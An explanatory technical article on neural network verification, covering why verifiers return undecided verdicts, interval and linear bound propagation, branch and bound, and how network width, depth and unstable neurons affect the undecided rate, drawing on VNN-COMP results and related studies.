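# How the rate of undecided verdicts changes as verified neural networks grow

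## What does it mean for a verifier to leave a question undecided?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a stated property, and tries either to prove that the property holds or to find an input that breaks it. Often it can do neither within its limits, and it returns the verdict "unknown". Whether these undecided verdicts become more frequent as networks grow matters to anyone who wants guarantees about large models, but the answer depends on what the verdict means and what causes it.

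### Networks and properties

A feedforward network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write it as a chain of simpler functions called layers. Some layers compute weighted sums, Ax + b, where A and b hold the parameters that training adjusts. Others apply a fixed non-linear function to each number separately. The usual choice in verification work is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU unit is called a neuron.

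ReLUs make a network hard to check over a range of inputs. Each ReLU is one linear function when its input is positive and another when its input is negative, so the network is made up of linear pieces, and there can be a very large number of them. If every layer were just a weighted sum, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and checking it would be trivial.

A property consists of a condition on a network's input and a condition on its output, and it holds if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, a review of the annual contest for verifiers that began in 2020. One of their examples comes from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.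 The property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not rank "strong left" or "strong right" as the worst option. An input that meets the first condition but produces an output that violates the second is a counterexample.

The standard case is local robustness. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and let every pixel change by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The property holds if every image in the resulting box still gets the right class t. For ordinary 8-bit images a radius of 2/255 means two brightness steps per pixel, which a person would hardly notice. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reduce the question to the sign of one number, the worst-case margin:

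m = the minimum of f(x′)ₜ − f(x′)ᵢ over all images x′ in the box and all wrong classes i

The network is robust at that image if m is positive, and some image in the box gets a wrong class if m is negative. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that computing m exactly is NP-hard, so verifiers compute a provable lower bound L instead. A positive L proves that the property holds, but a negative L leaves the question undecided because m could still be on either side of zero.

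### Three verdicts

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses "instance" for one network, one property and one time limit, and "benchmark" for a set of related instances. An instance is verified if the verifier proves the property, falsified if it produces a counterexample, and undecided if it does neither. The decided fraction of a benchmark is the share of its instances that are verified or falsified, and the undecided rate is the share that are undecided.

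A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, so soundness alone does not guarantee that a verifier settles any questions. A verifier is complete if it would settle every instance given unlimited time and memory. In practice time is limited, so complete verifiers leave questions undecided too. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that also won the 2026 competition, with a limit of 45 seconds of search per query. The share of instances that timed out was 1% for both handwritten digits and small photographs, 1.6% for traffic signs, and 5% for TaxiNet, a network for aircraft taxiing.

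Even a sound verifier's "verified" verdict may not hold for the deployed network. The verifier proves statements about the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change a result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in double precision equals 0 if the computer works from left to right and rounds down, and 1 if it subtracts first. The researchers built networks whose harmful behaviour appears only in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong verdicts on these networks.

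### Why a verdict comes back undecided

At least four things can leave an instance undecided, and they have little to do with one another.

A verifier may leave a question undecided because its bounds are too loose. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, looks for a counterexample, computes bounds, and returns "unknown" if the bounds do not suffice. More elaborate verifiers keep refining, and the usual reason they leave a question undecided is that they run out of time. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) gives pseudocode that returns "Unknown" if any cases are still unresolved at the time limit. A verifier can also run out of memory before it reaches the time limit, or it may be unable to handle the network. Agate, an early-stage tool, could not process operations whose output shape depends on the input,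 and SobolBox, a tool that works by sampling, returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective input dimensions.

When a verifier leaves a question undecided because it does not support an operation in the network, more programming will usually fix the problem. Loose bounds and timeouts reflect more of the mathematical difficulty of the question. But the competition awards zero points for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown", and its per-benchmark results do not separate them.

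Manino and colleagues counted timeouts, memory failures and "unknown" verdicts separately when they ran eight general software verifiers, rather than tools built for neural networks, on 912 pieces of C code implementing networks and parts of networks. ESBMC timed out on 539 and ran out of memory on 211, while 2LS timed out on 4 and returned "unknown" on 894. Across all eight tools, more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the 900-second limit, but almost a third came in the first seconds. Manino and colleagues take this to mean that many tools reject the code.

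Dedicated network verifiers have the same problem in a milder form. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed instances whose properties are true by design in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. Of these, 18 use linear attention, a variant of the mechanism at the heart of transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 18. Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum proved none because they did not support the network's operations, so their results don't show how hard the 18 questions were.

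### An example by hand

Suppose a network has one input x in [−1, 1], two neurons, and one output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and let the property be y ≤ 1.5. One of the two terms is always zero, so y is the absolute value of x. It never exceeds 1, so the property holds with a margin of at least 0.5.

A verifier does not start from that insight. It uses bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges for each layer's values from the input to the output. The simplest version keeps one interval per value:

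- x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x).
- The sum lies in [0, 2].

The verifier leaves the question undecided because the upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, which rules out a proof, and no counterexample exists for it to find. For y to reach 2, x would have to equal 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't include the fact that both neurons depend on the same x.

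Now replace the intervals with straight lines. For a ReLU whose input t runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line through its two end points never falls below it:

ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l) / (u − l)

This is a relaxation, a simpler function or set that contains the true one. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. The bound is loose at x = 0, where it allows 1 and the true value is 0, but the proof still works because the bound is exact at x = ±1, where y reaches its maximum.

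Splitting the input range at zero also proves that y ≤ 1. If x is in [0, 1], then ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x is in [−1, 0], the two neurons swap roles and the same bound holds. Plain intervals prove the bound on each half, although they failed on the whole range. A neuron is unstable when its input can be either negative or positive within the allowed inputs. Both neurons are unstable over [−1, 1] but stable over each half.

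The verdict changed while the network stayed the same, so an undecided verdict is a property of the verifier and the instance together, not of the network. It also depends on the size of the input range. With x in [−ε, ε], the interval bound is 2ε while the true maximum is ε, so interval bounds are enough to prove y ≤ 1.5 only up to ε = 0.75, although the property holds up to ε = 1.5.

Troxell and colleagues built 14 true instances with the same structure. Each uses pairs of neurons with inputs w·x + b₁ and −w·x + b₂, arranged so that at least one neuron in each pair is active for every allowed input. A relaxation that treats the neurons independently does not capture this constraint. With 600 seconds per instance, PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT proved 6 and Marabou proved 2.

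### What a modern verifier does, in order

Most leading verifiers combine these techniques and run the faster ones first. The evaluation in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is typical. For each correctly classified image, it starts with an attack, a fast search for a counterexample. If the attack fails, it tries interval bounds, then CROWN, which carries linear bounds like those above through the whole network, then α-CROWN, which tunes those bounds to tighten them. Any image still undecided goes to the full search of α,β-CROWN. The time limit is 400 seconds for that stage and 1,000 seconds per image overall.

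The attack comes first because a counterexample settles the question immediately. Without it, a verifier could spend its whole time limit trying to prove a false property, and a loose bound can never show that a property fails. Troxell and colleagues note that attacks often falsify non-robust instances quickly. If the attack fails, a counterexample may still exist where it did not search, so the proof stages have to follow.

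The last stage is branch and bound, which splits an undecided question into smaller cases and bounds each one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the motive in terms of false alarms: a relaxation may fail to prove a property that in fact holds, and splitting makes the relaxation more precise. In the version that *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes, each split fixes one ReLU as either active or inactive. The procedure goes roughly like this:

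1. Keep a list of open cases, which at the start contains only the original question.
2. Take a case, pick an unstable neuron, and make two new cases, one for each sign of its input.
3. Run bound propagation again on both, using the extra information.
4. Drop every case whose lower bound L is now positive, and put the others back on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty (verified), when a counterexample turns up (falsified) or when time runs out (undecided).

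Once every neuron in a case has a fixed sign, the network is linear in that case and the verifier can compute an exact answer, which is why the method can be complete. But k unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵏ cases, so the verifier depends on good bounds to settle most of them early.

Results from the 2026 competition show how much the later stages contribute. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN were run on the same 200 instances, from two networks that classify small photographs into 100 classes. Each verifier falsified 33 instances. Of the rest, SuperSimple verified none and α,β-CROWN verified 127, so SuperSimple left 83.5% of the instances undecided and α,β-CROWN left 20%. Hardware may explain some of the gap, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU.

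### From verdicts to certified accuracy

Many papers report certified accuracy instead of an undecided rate. The two can be related by dividing the test set into four groups: images the network misclassifies even when they are unchanged, images for which the verifier finds a counterexample within the radius, images on which it proves the network robust, and images it leaves undecided.

Ladner and colleagues report the standard accuracy (83.54%), certified accuracy and timeouts for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used a radius of 2/255 and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. These figures are enough to fill in all four groups, because the falsified share can be found by subtraction, assuming every undecided image was a timeout.

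| Outcome | Share of 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 16.46% |
| Falsified | 10.92% |
| Certified | 66.04% |
| Undecided | 6.58% |

The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly, whether or not anyone can prove it. It includes all the certified images, none of the misclassified or falsified ones, and an unknown part of the undecided ones:

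certified ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ certified + undecided

This network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A stronger verifier raises the lower limit and a stronger attack reduces the upper one, without any change to the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certified accuracy is only the lower limit, and they insist that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no workable way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but inputs may lie so close to its decision boundary that the certificates are worthless.

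Low certified accuracy can come from a fragile network or a weak proof, and the share of undecided verdicts shows which. The choice of verifier can also favour some networks over others. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), networks trained against one relaxation could show lower verified robustness when the verifier used a different one.

The undecided rate depends on the denominator. The 658 undecided images in the table are 6.6% of the test set, 7.9% of the correctly classified images, and 9.1% of the images that survived the attack and needed a proof. The last figure is closest to the verifier's failure rate on hard cases, but papers most often report the first. When a network misclassifies more images, the verifier has fewer left to decide, so a falling rate over the whole test set can simply reflect a worse classifier.

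### What "size" means

"Larger network" is also ambiguous. Size usually means the number of parameters, but it can also mean the number of neurons, the width (neurons per layer), the depth (number of layers) or the input dimension (the number of inputs, or the number that the property allows to vary).

The number of neurons in a network and the number of weights can differ by orders of magnitude. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, so a 3 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 image has nine weights and produces 1,024 neurons. A fully connected layer with the same number of inputs and outputs needs more than a million weights. Doubling the width of a fully connected network doubles its neurons but roughly quadruples the weights between hidden layers, whereas doubling the depth roughly doubles both.

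The size ranking of the competition's benchmarks also depends on whether one counts parameters or inputs. Ladner and colleagues list the image classifier VGGNet16 at 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, and small vision transformers at 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs. They also list an image-generating network with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. It has far more parameters than the transformers but the same input dimension as ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 neurons in six layers and 13,000 parameters.

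The worst-case amount of computation a complete verifier needs depends on the number of non-linear units, as Manino and colleagues note, so the neuron count is a better guide to difficulty than the parameter count. But only unstable neurons need splitting, and their number depends on the weights and ε as well as the architecture. As an extreme case, Troxell and colleagues used networks whose first layers map every allowed input to the same point, so the later layers can be any width and depth without affecting the answer. Four of their five verifiers proved all five such instances, in under six seconds on average.

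## Why would a larger network leave more questions undecided?

A larger network can give a verifier looser bounds, more cases to split, and more work in each case. These effects compound, because a verifier with looser bounds has to split further before it can decide a case. But they also depend on the weights and the allowed inputs, and some networks can grow a great deal without causing any of them.

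### Bounds that widen layer by layer

Consider a fully connected layer with n inputs, each of which can move by up to δ either side of its central value. Each output is a weighted sum of these inputs. It moves furthest when every input moves in whichever direction pushes the sum the same way, so the radius (half the width) of the output's interval is

δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Training usually starts from random weights. A common choice for ReLU networks is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the growth of the interval then takes three lines to work out:

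1. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of |w| is σ√(2/π).
2. Here σ = √(2/n), so the average is 2/√(πn).
3. Adding up n such terms gives 2√(n/π).

The layer therefore multiplies the radius by about 11 if n = 100 and by about 36 if n = 1,000.

The ReLU then halves this growth on average. It leaves an entirely positive interval unchanged, shrinks an entirely negative one to a point, and removes the negative part of one that crosses zero. With random weights, an interval centred on c is as likely as one centred on −c, and their radii after the ReLU always add up to one original radius. The net growth factor per layer is therefore √(n/π), or about 5.6 for n = 100 and 18 for n = 1,000.

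After the first layer, each interval is exact, however wide it is, because some corner of the input box pushes the neuron to each end of its range. Intervals can first become wider than the true range in the second layer, where interval arithmetic treats the first layer's outputs as independent although they all come from the same inputs. When one input moves, its effect reaches a second-layer neuron along many paths, some raising the value and some lowering it, and most of the effect cancels. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of these effects, so nothing cancels. A sum of n terms with random signs grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n.

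If ε is small enough that no neuron switches between active and inactive, the true radius stays roughly constant after the first layer. The weight variance 2/n is popular because it produces this stability by offsetting the half of the neurons that are inactive. The interval radius keeps growing multiplicatively from layer to layer. The table gives both radii for random weights, as multiples of ε, before each layer's ReLU.

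| Layer | True radius, n = 100 | Interval radius, n = 100 | True radius, n = 1,000 | Interval radius, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 11 | 64 | 36 | 640 |
| 3 | 11 | 360 | 36 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 11 | 2,000 | 36 | 200,000 |

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) expresses this comparison as a ratio called tightness, which is the width of the smallest box containing the network's true outputs divided by the width of the box that intervals give. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact. The paper proves that for two layers of random weights with no ReLU between them, tightness falls in proportion to 1/√width. At a width of 500, it is about 0.056. A ReLU between the layers raises it by a factor of about √2 when the layers are wide. The upper bound on tightness shrinks exponentially as layers are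 added, so six linear layers of width 500 have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Scaling all the weights down does not change tightness, because both boxes shrink by the same factor.

Their measurements on an untrained seven-layer convolutional network matched the theory, with tightness declining polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, both with and without ReLUs. Training can change this pattern. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on interval bounds, tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose again. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width lowered tightness only gradually. For the same four-layer architecture at a radius of 2/255, tightness was 0.001 after training on adversarial examples (inputs from an attack) and 0.803 after training on interval bounds.

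Leading verifiers mostly rely on linear bounds, which preserve much of the cancellation, so the figures in the table overstate their difficulties. If every neuron is stable, the network is a single linear function over the allowed inputs and linear bounds are exact, however wide or deep it is. Looseness enters only at the unstable neurons. For a neuron whose input runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the line above the ReLU is furthest from it at zero, where the gap is

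u|l| / (u − l)

For a range from −r to r, the gap is r/2. Wider ranges in early layers therefore make more of the later neurons unstable and also widen the gap at each of them.

Troxell and colleagues looked for signs of this in verifiers' timeouts. They estimated each instance's smallest margin by sampling and compared it with the lower bound computed from intervals. In a benchmark of fully connected digit classifiers, the bound for the last 16 instances fell below the sampled margin by at least 200,000 times that margin, a gap several orders of magnitude larger than for the others. The researchers interpreted this as the main obstacle there. They also built networks that behave so simply on the allowed inputs that checking the corners of the input box is enough for a proof. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out on these networks as the interval bounds loosened.

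The same researchers built a family of deep networks in which bounds do not widen. They scaled each convolutional block so that it shrinks any change in its input by at least a fixed factor. To do this, they kept the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron below 1. This sum is exactly the factor by which an interval grows, so extra layers make the intervals narrower. All five verifiers proved all 50 of these instances. Few trained networks have this property, but depth evidently loosens bounds only when the weights are large enough to widen the intervals.

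### How many cases a verifier has to visit

The k unstable neurons in a network can be active or inactive in at most 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a trillion for k = 40. Realistic image classifiers have tens of thousands of neurons. Verifiers don't have to check every combination, because settling one case early also settles every case that branches from it. Without this shortcut, they would fail on almost every problem.

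Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, give an example small enough to follow. The network has two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs, and the property is that the first output is always larger than the second. Four neurons allow 16 combinations. Their verifier, VeriStable, goes through them like this:

- It bounds the whole question first. All four neurons look unstable, and the lower bound on the difference between the outputs is −0.1663, which is not enough for a proof.
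- It tightens the neurons' ranges by linear programming (exact optimisation over linear constraints). One neuron's range moves from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9], so that neuron is stable after all and 8 combinations remain. The lower bound rises to −0.0942.
- It splits another neuron. If that neuron is inactive, the lower bound is 0.0001. This is just above zero, so the case is closed and four combinations go with it.
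- If the neuron is active, the lower bound is −0.0941, and VeriStable has to split again.

The verifier closed the inactive case by a margin of 0.0001. With slightly looser bounds, it would have had to split that case too. The split improved the bound enough to close the inactive case but barely improved it in the other case.

As a rough model, suppose k unstable neurons contribute equally to the looseness of the bound, each split removes one neuron's share in both resulting cases, and a proof requires removing a quarter of the total. The verifier then needs k/4 splits along every path, which produces 2^(k/4) cases. For k = 40 that is 1,024 cases, compared with about a trillion if it split all 40 neurons. Doubling k to 80 raises the number to about a million. Good bounds make the exponent smaller, but the number of cases still grows exponentially with k if the verifier has to split a fixed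 share of the unstable neurons.

Real search trees are lopsided, so the order of splitting matters a lot. *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on choosing splits by reinforcement learning, describes verifiers that pick the next ReLU using what they have learned about the current case, such as its bounds. A split may also stabilise other neurons, so the verifier never needs to split them. VeriStable looks for such neurons in every case. Together with parallel search and restarts, this let it solve 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it builds on. In 2025, α,β-CROWN gained a related technique that discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. Its developers reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that this more than halved both problem size and running time on networks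 that certify the stability of a controller.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) put the limit of methods that encode the network as logical or linear constraints at around 100,000 ReLUs, a scale that Tjeng and colleagues had reached in 2019. Only unstable ReLUs count towards k, and according to Mao and colleagues, they make up only about 1% of neurons for the networks and radii common in the literature, which would leave roughly 1,000 out of 100,000. Researchers have been trying to reduce the number of unstable neurons for some time. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards stable neurons. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) instead removed stable neurons from finished networks before verification. An always-inactive neuron can be deleted because it outputs zero, and an always-active one can be merged into the next layer because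 it only computes a weighted sum.

If the unstable share stays at 1%, a network with twice as many neurons has twice the exponent. The share may change, however, because it depends on training and on ε. It also doesn't predict difficulty by itself. Troxell and colleagues found that it had little effect on the timeout rate when a network's margin was sensitive to only a few inputs, and more effect when sensitivity was spread over many. One plausible reason is that when only a few inputs matter, a verifier can split them and stabilise many neurons at once.

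### What each case costs

A larger network also takes longer to bound. Running a network with L layers of n neurons once takes about Ln² multiplications, and interval bounds take only a small multiple of that. Linear bounds are dearer. To bound a neuron, CROWN rewrites it as a linear function of the layer below, then of the layer below that, and so on down to the input. Each such step costs about n² multiplications for one neuron and n³ for a layer of n neurons. Layer 2 needs one step, layer 3 needs two, and the total is

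n³ × L(L − 1)/2

For six layers of 1,000 neurons, this takes 15 billion multiplications, while running the network once takes 6 million. Doubling the width increases the 15 billion figure eightfold, and doubling the depth increases it a little over fourfold.

To reduce this computation, a verifier can keep the hidden layers' bounds from the first pass and recompute only the output's for each case. The computation per case then grows with network size at roughly the same rate as an ordinary run of the network. However, the hidden layers' bounds don't reflect the information gained from the split, so the verifier may have to split more often.

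Memory can be the tighter constraint. The linear functions that connect one layer to another need one coefficient for each pair of neurons. Two convolutional layers with 16 channels of 32 × 32 values have 16,384 neurons each, so a full set of coefficients between them has 268 million entries and takes up about 1.1 GB at four bytes each. The GPU that most teams used in the 2026 competition has 24 GB. Verifiers reduce their memory use by exploiting the sparseness of convolutions and skipping stable neurons. But they get much of their speed from bounding many cases at once, and fewer cases fit in memory when the network is larger. Ladner and colleagues report that the only benchmark-specific tuning in Agate, the early-stage tool, was to process smaller batches when the models were large.

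The extra time per case affects the undecided rate less than one might expect, as long as the network fits in memory. If every split doubles the number of cases, a verifier that is eight times slower completes only three fewer levels of splitting in the same time, and a machine that is ten times faster completes just over three more. The effect is much more serious when the time per case and the number of cases rise together. In the rough model above, going from 40 to 80 unstable neurons multiplied the number of cases by about 1,000. If the width doubled as well, each case would take four to eight times as long. A question that took one second would then take between one and two and a half hours, far beyond the usual time limit of a few minutes.

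### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

Larger networks usually differ from smaller ones in several ways, including the function they compute, so comparing them can't show which difference made verification harder. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) avoids this problem with ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons but give the same output for every input. The rewritten network therefore satisfies the same properties and has the same counterexamples as the original.

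The trick rests on an identity that is true for every number t:

ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t

In their example, x₁ lies between 1 and 4, x₂ lies between 1 and 2, and one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). Its input lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active and no verifier would split it. ReluSplitter picks an offset inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5), whose input runs from −1.5 to 2.5
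- b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5), whose input runs from −2.5 to 1.5
- merged = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

By the identity, a − b equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, and adding 4.5 restores the original sum. But a and b are both unstable, and the network already had two other unstable neurons, so the nominal number of combinations rises from 2² to 2⁴.

The bounds also become looser. When x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, both a and b are exactly zero, but the gap formula gives 2.5 × 1.5 / 4 ≈ 0.94 for each. A relaxation that handles them separately therefore allows a − b to be wrong by 0.94 in either direction, whereas the original neuron needed no relaxation. However, the number of cases to check grows less than it seems to, because the inputs of a and b always have opposite signs. Fixing one fixes the other, so each replaced neuron adds one choice instead of two, and a verifier that takes this into account does much less work.

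Rewriting also makes the network bigger, since two neurons replace one and the merging step adds a layer. Li and Nguyen controlled for this with a second copy of each network, which had the same added structure but parameters that created no new instability. They started from instances that verifiers could solve quickly, gave the rewritten versions three times the time limit, and took the median time over five runs. The table shows the extra time as a multiple of the original, so 1.0 means verification took twice as long.

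| Benchmark | Verifier | Same size, no added instability (mean) | Added instability (mean) | Added instability (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| MNIST FC, fully connected digit classifiers | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 |
| Oval21, convolutional photo classifiers | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
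| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 |
| SRI ResNet, convolutional with skip connections | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 |

In most rows, the extra size added about a tenth to the running time, while the extra instability added several times the original time. The medians are much lower than the means because many instances were so easy that start-up took most of their running time, and added instability barely slowed them. Harder instances generally slowed down more, although the time limit often prevented the full slowdown from being measured. The largest slowdowns, up to about 185-fold, typically came from easy instances, which could slow down by a larger factor before reaching the limit.

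All four verifiers in the experiment had solved the 41 original MNIST FC instances. On the destabilised versions, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, but nnenum timed out on 1, α,β-CROWN on 3 and Marabou on 13. The undecided rate, which had been zero for every verifier, now ranged from 0% to 32%. When Li and Nguyen gave 55 destabilised convolutional instances that had timed out more time, 20 minutes each, only 7 became solvable.

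This is good evidence that unstable neurons cause difficulty rather than merely accompany it. It is weaker evidence about how much of the difficulty they explain when networks grow in the ordinary way, because ReluSplitter adds them in artificial pairs that a wider trained network would not contain. Size and structure also had effects that instability does not explain. α,β-CROWN timed out on some of the SRI ResNet control copies although it quickly solved both the original and the destabilised version, and Marabou was consistently faster on the enlarged MNIST FC controls than on the originals.

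ReluSplitter has since supplied a benchmark for the annual competition. The 2026 edition used 120 instances, and both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which came second overall, decided every one.

SuperSimple, which never splits, decided 43.3% of the properties. It found all 24 counterexamples in the set and proved 28 of the 96 true properties, leaving the other 68 undecided. NeuralSAT, which does split, proved 84 of the 96 and left 12 undecided. Since the set mixes rewritten networks with originals, some of the 68 may have needed splitting even without ReluSplitter's changes.

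## What happens when only width or depth changes?

To see how much harder larger versions of an ordinary network are to verify, researchers need networks that share a design and training method but differ in size. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six such networks while preparing Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark for the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report the results.

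### Wider versions of the same classifier

The six networks form three pairs, each made up of CNN-7, a convolutional network with seven layers, and Wide CNN-7, which has the same layers but wider. Two pairs classify CIFAR-10 photographs, one at a radius of 2/255 and the other at 8/255. The third classifies TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at 1/255. Kaulen used certified training for all six networks, which optimises a network partly on the kind of bounds the verifier computes. α,β-CROWN then ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs.

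The table's last column gives timeouts as a share of the images that needed a proof, meaning those that α,β-CROWN either certified or left undecided.

| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for true robust accuracy | Timeouts among images needing a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% | 9.1% |
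| | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% | 3.6% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% | 3.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% | 7.8% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% | 12.4% |

The wide network timed out more than twice as often as the standard one in the first pair and 1.7 times as often in the third. In the 8/255 pair the counts were nearly equal, at 134 and 132. Both increases are much larger than the variation expected from the choice of test images. With 10,000 images per network, the gap in the first pair is 7.75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.4, and the gap in the third is 1.65 points, with a standard error of about 0.25.

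Training is a more serious worry, because each row describes a single trained network. Kaulen's training method, MTL-IBP, combines a loss on adversarial examples with a loss on interval bounds. More weight on the interval loss generally makes a network easier to verify but less accurate. At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one on unchanged images and has fewer certificates, but a lower weight on the interval loss could produce that pattern at any width. Ladner and colleagues don't report these weights or how much wider the wide networks are. It is plausible that width causes some of the increase, since Mao and colleagues found that widening a seven-layer network gradually loosened its interval bounds even after training on them, but how much of the 7.75 points comes from width is unknown.

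The wide network's much lower certified accuracy at 2/255 comes entirely from extra timeouts, so that figure alone makes the network look less robust than the falsification results do. By subtraction, α,β-CROWN falsified 10.76% of the images for the wide network and 10.92% for the standard one.

Either network could therefore be the more robust one, since the wide network's range in the table contains the standard network's range. Suppose that the same share p of the timed-out images is in fact robust for both networks. Their true robust accuracies, in per cent, are then

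- standard: 66.04 + 6.58p
- wide: 60.28 + 14.33p

These are equal when p = 5.76/7.75, or about 0.74. If more than about 74% of the timed-out images are robust, the wide network is better, and its lower certified accuracy comes from the time limit. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, but if both networks in a pair have the same p, the standard network is ahead at 8/255 and the wide one is ahead on TinyImageNet, whatever the value of p.

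The ranges count every timeout as a correctly classified image. This is right if each property specifies the image's true class, because a misclassified image is then its own counterexample, which a verifier can find by testing just the centre of the box. If the properties instead specify the class the network predicts, some timeouts could be misclassified images. The upper limits would then be higher than necessary, although the ranges would still contain the true values. In all six rows, certified images and timeouts together stay at least 9 points below the accuracy on unchanged images, which is consistent with the properties specifying the true class but does not prove that they do.

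For the competition, Kaulen reduced the 60,000 questions to 60. Kaulen first sorted each network's questions into four groups, depending on whether α,β-CROWN had answered them within 10 seconds, in 10 to 100 seconds, in 100 to 1,000 seconds, or not at all. Kaulen then sampled two questions from each of the first two groups and three from each of the other two, for a total of ten per network.

This gives competitors a wide range of difficulty, but it also makes the six networks equally difficult by design. Three of each network's ten instances are former timeouts, whether the network's original rate was 14.33% or 1.32%, so the undecided rate on this benchmark can't be used to measure the effect of width. It also isn't comparable with the original overall rate of 4.99%. The competition allows six hours per benchmark, an average of at most 360 seconds per instance here. α,β-CROWN could therefore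 run out of time on some of the 18 instances that had taken it more than 100 seconds, as well as on the 18 it had never solved.

### One factor at a time

Older experiments varied width and depth separately, on much smaller networks. In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (2020), Xu, Shriver and colleagues trained classifiers for handwritten digits and changed one factor per trial. They measured running time in some trials and counted decided instances in others.

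| Factor | What changed | Verifier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 16, 64 or 256 in total, in four layers | Planet | Time could rise with more neurons |
| Layers | 1, 2 or 4, with 256 neurons in total | Planet | Time could rise with more layers |
| Layer type | Fully connected or convolutional | ERAN (DeepPoly) | Number decided varied |
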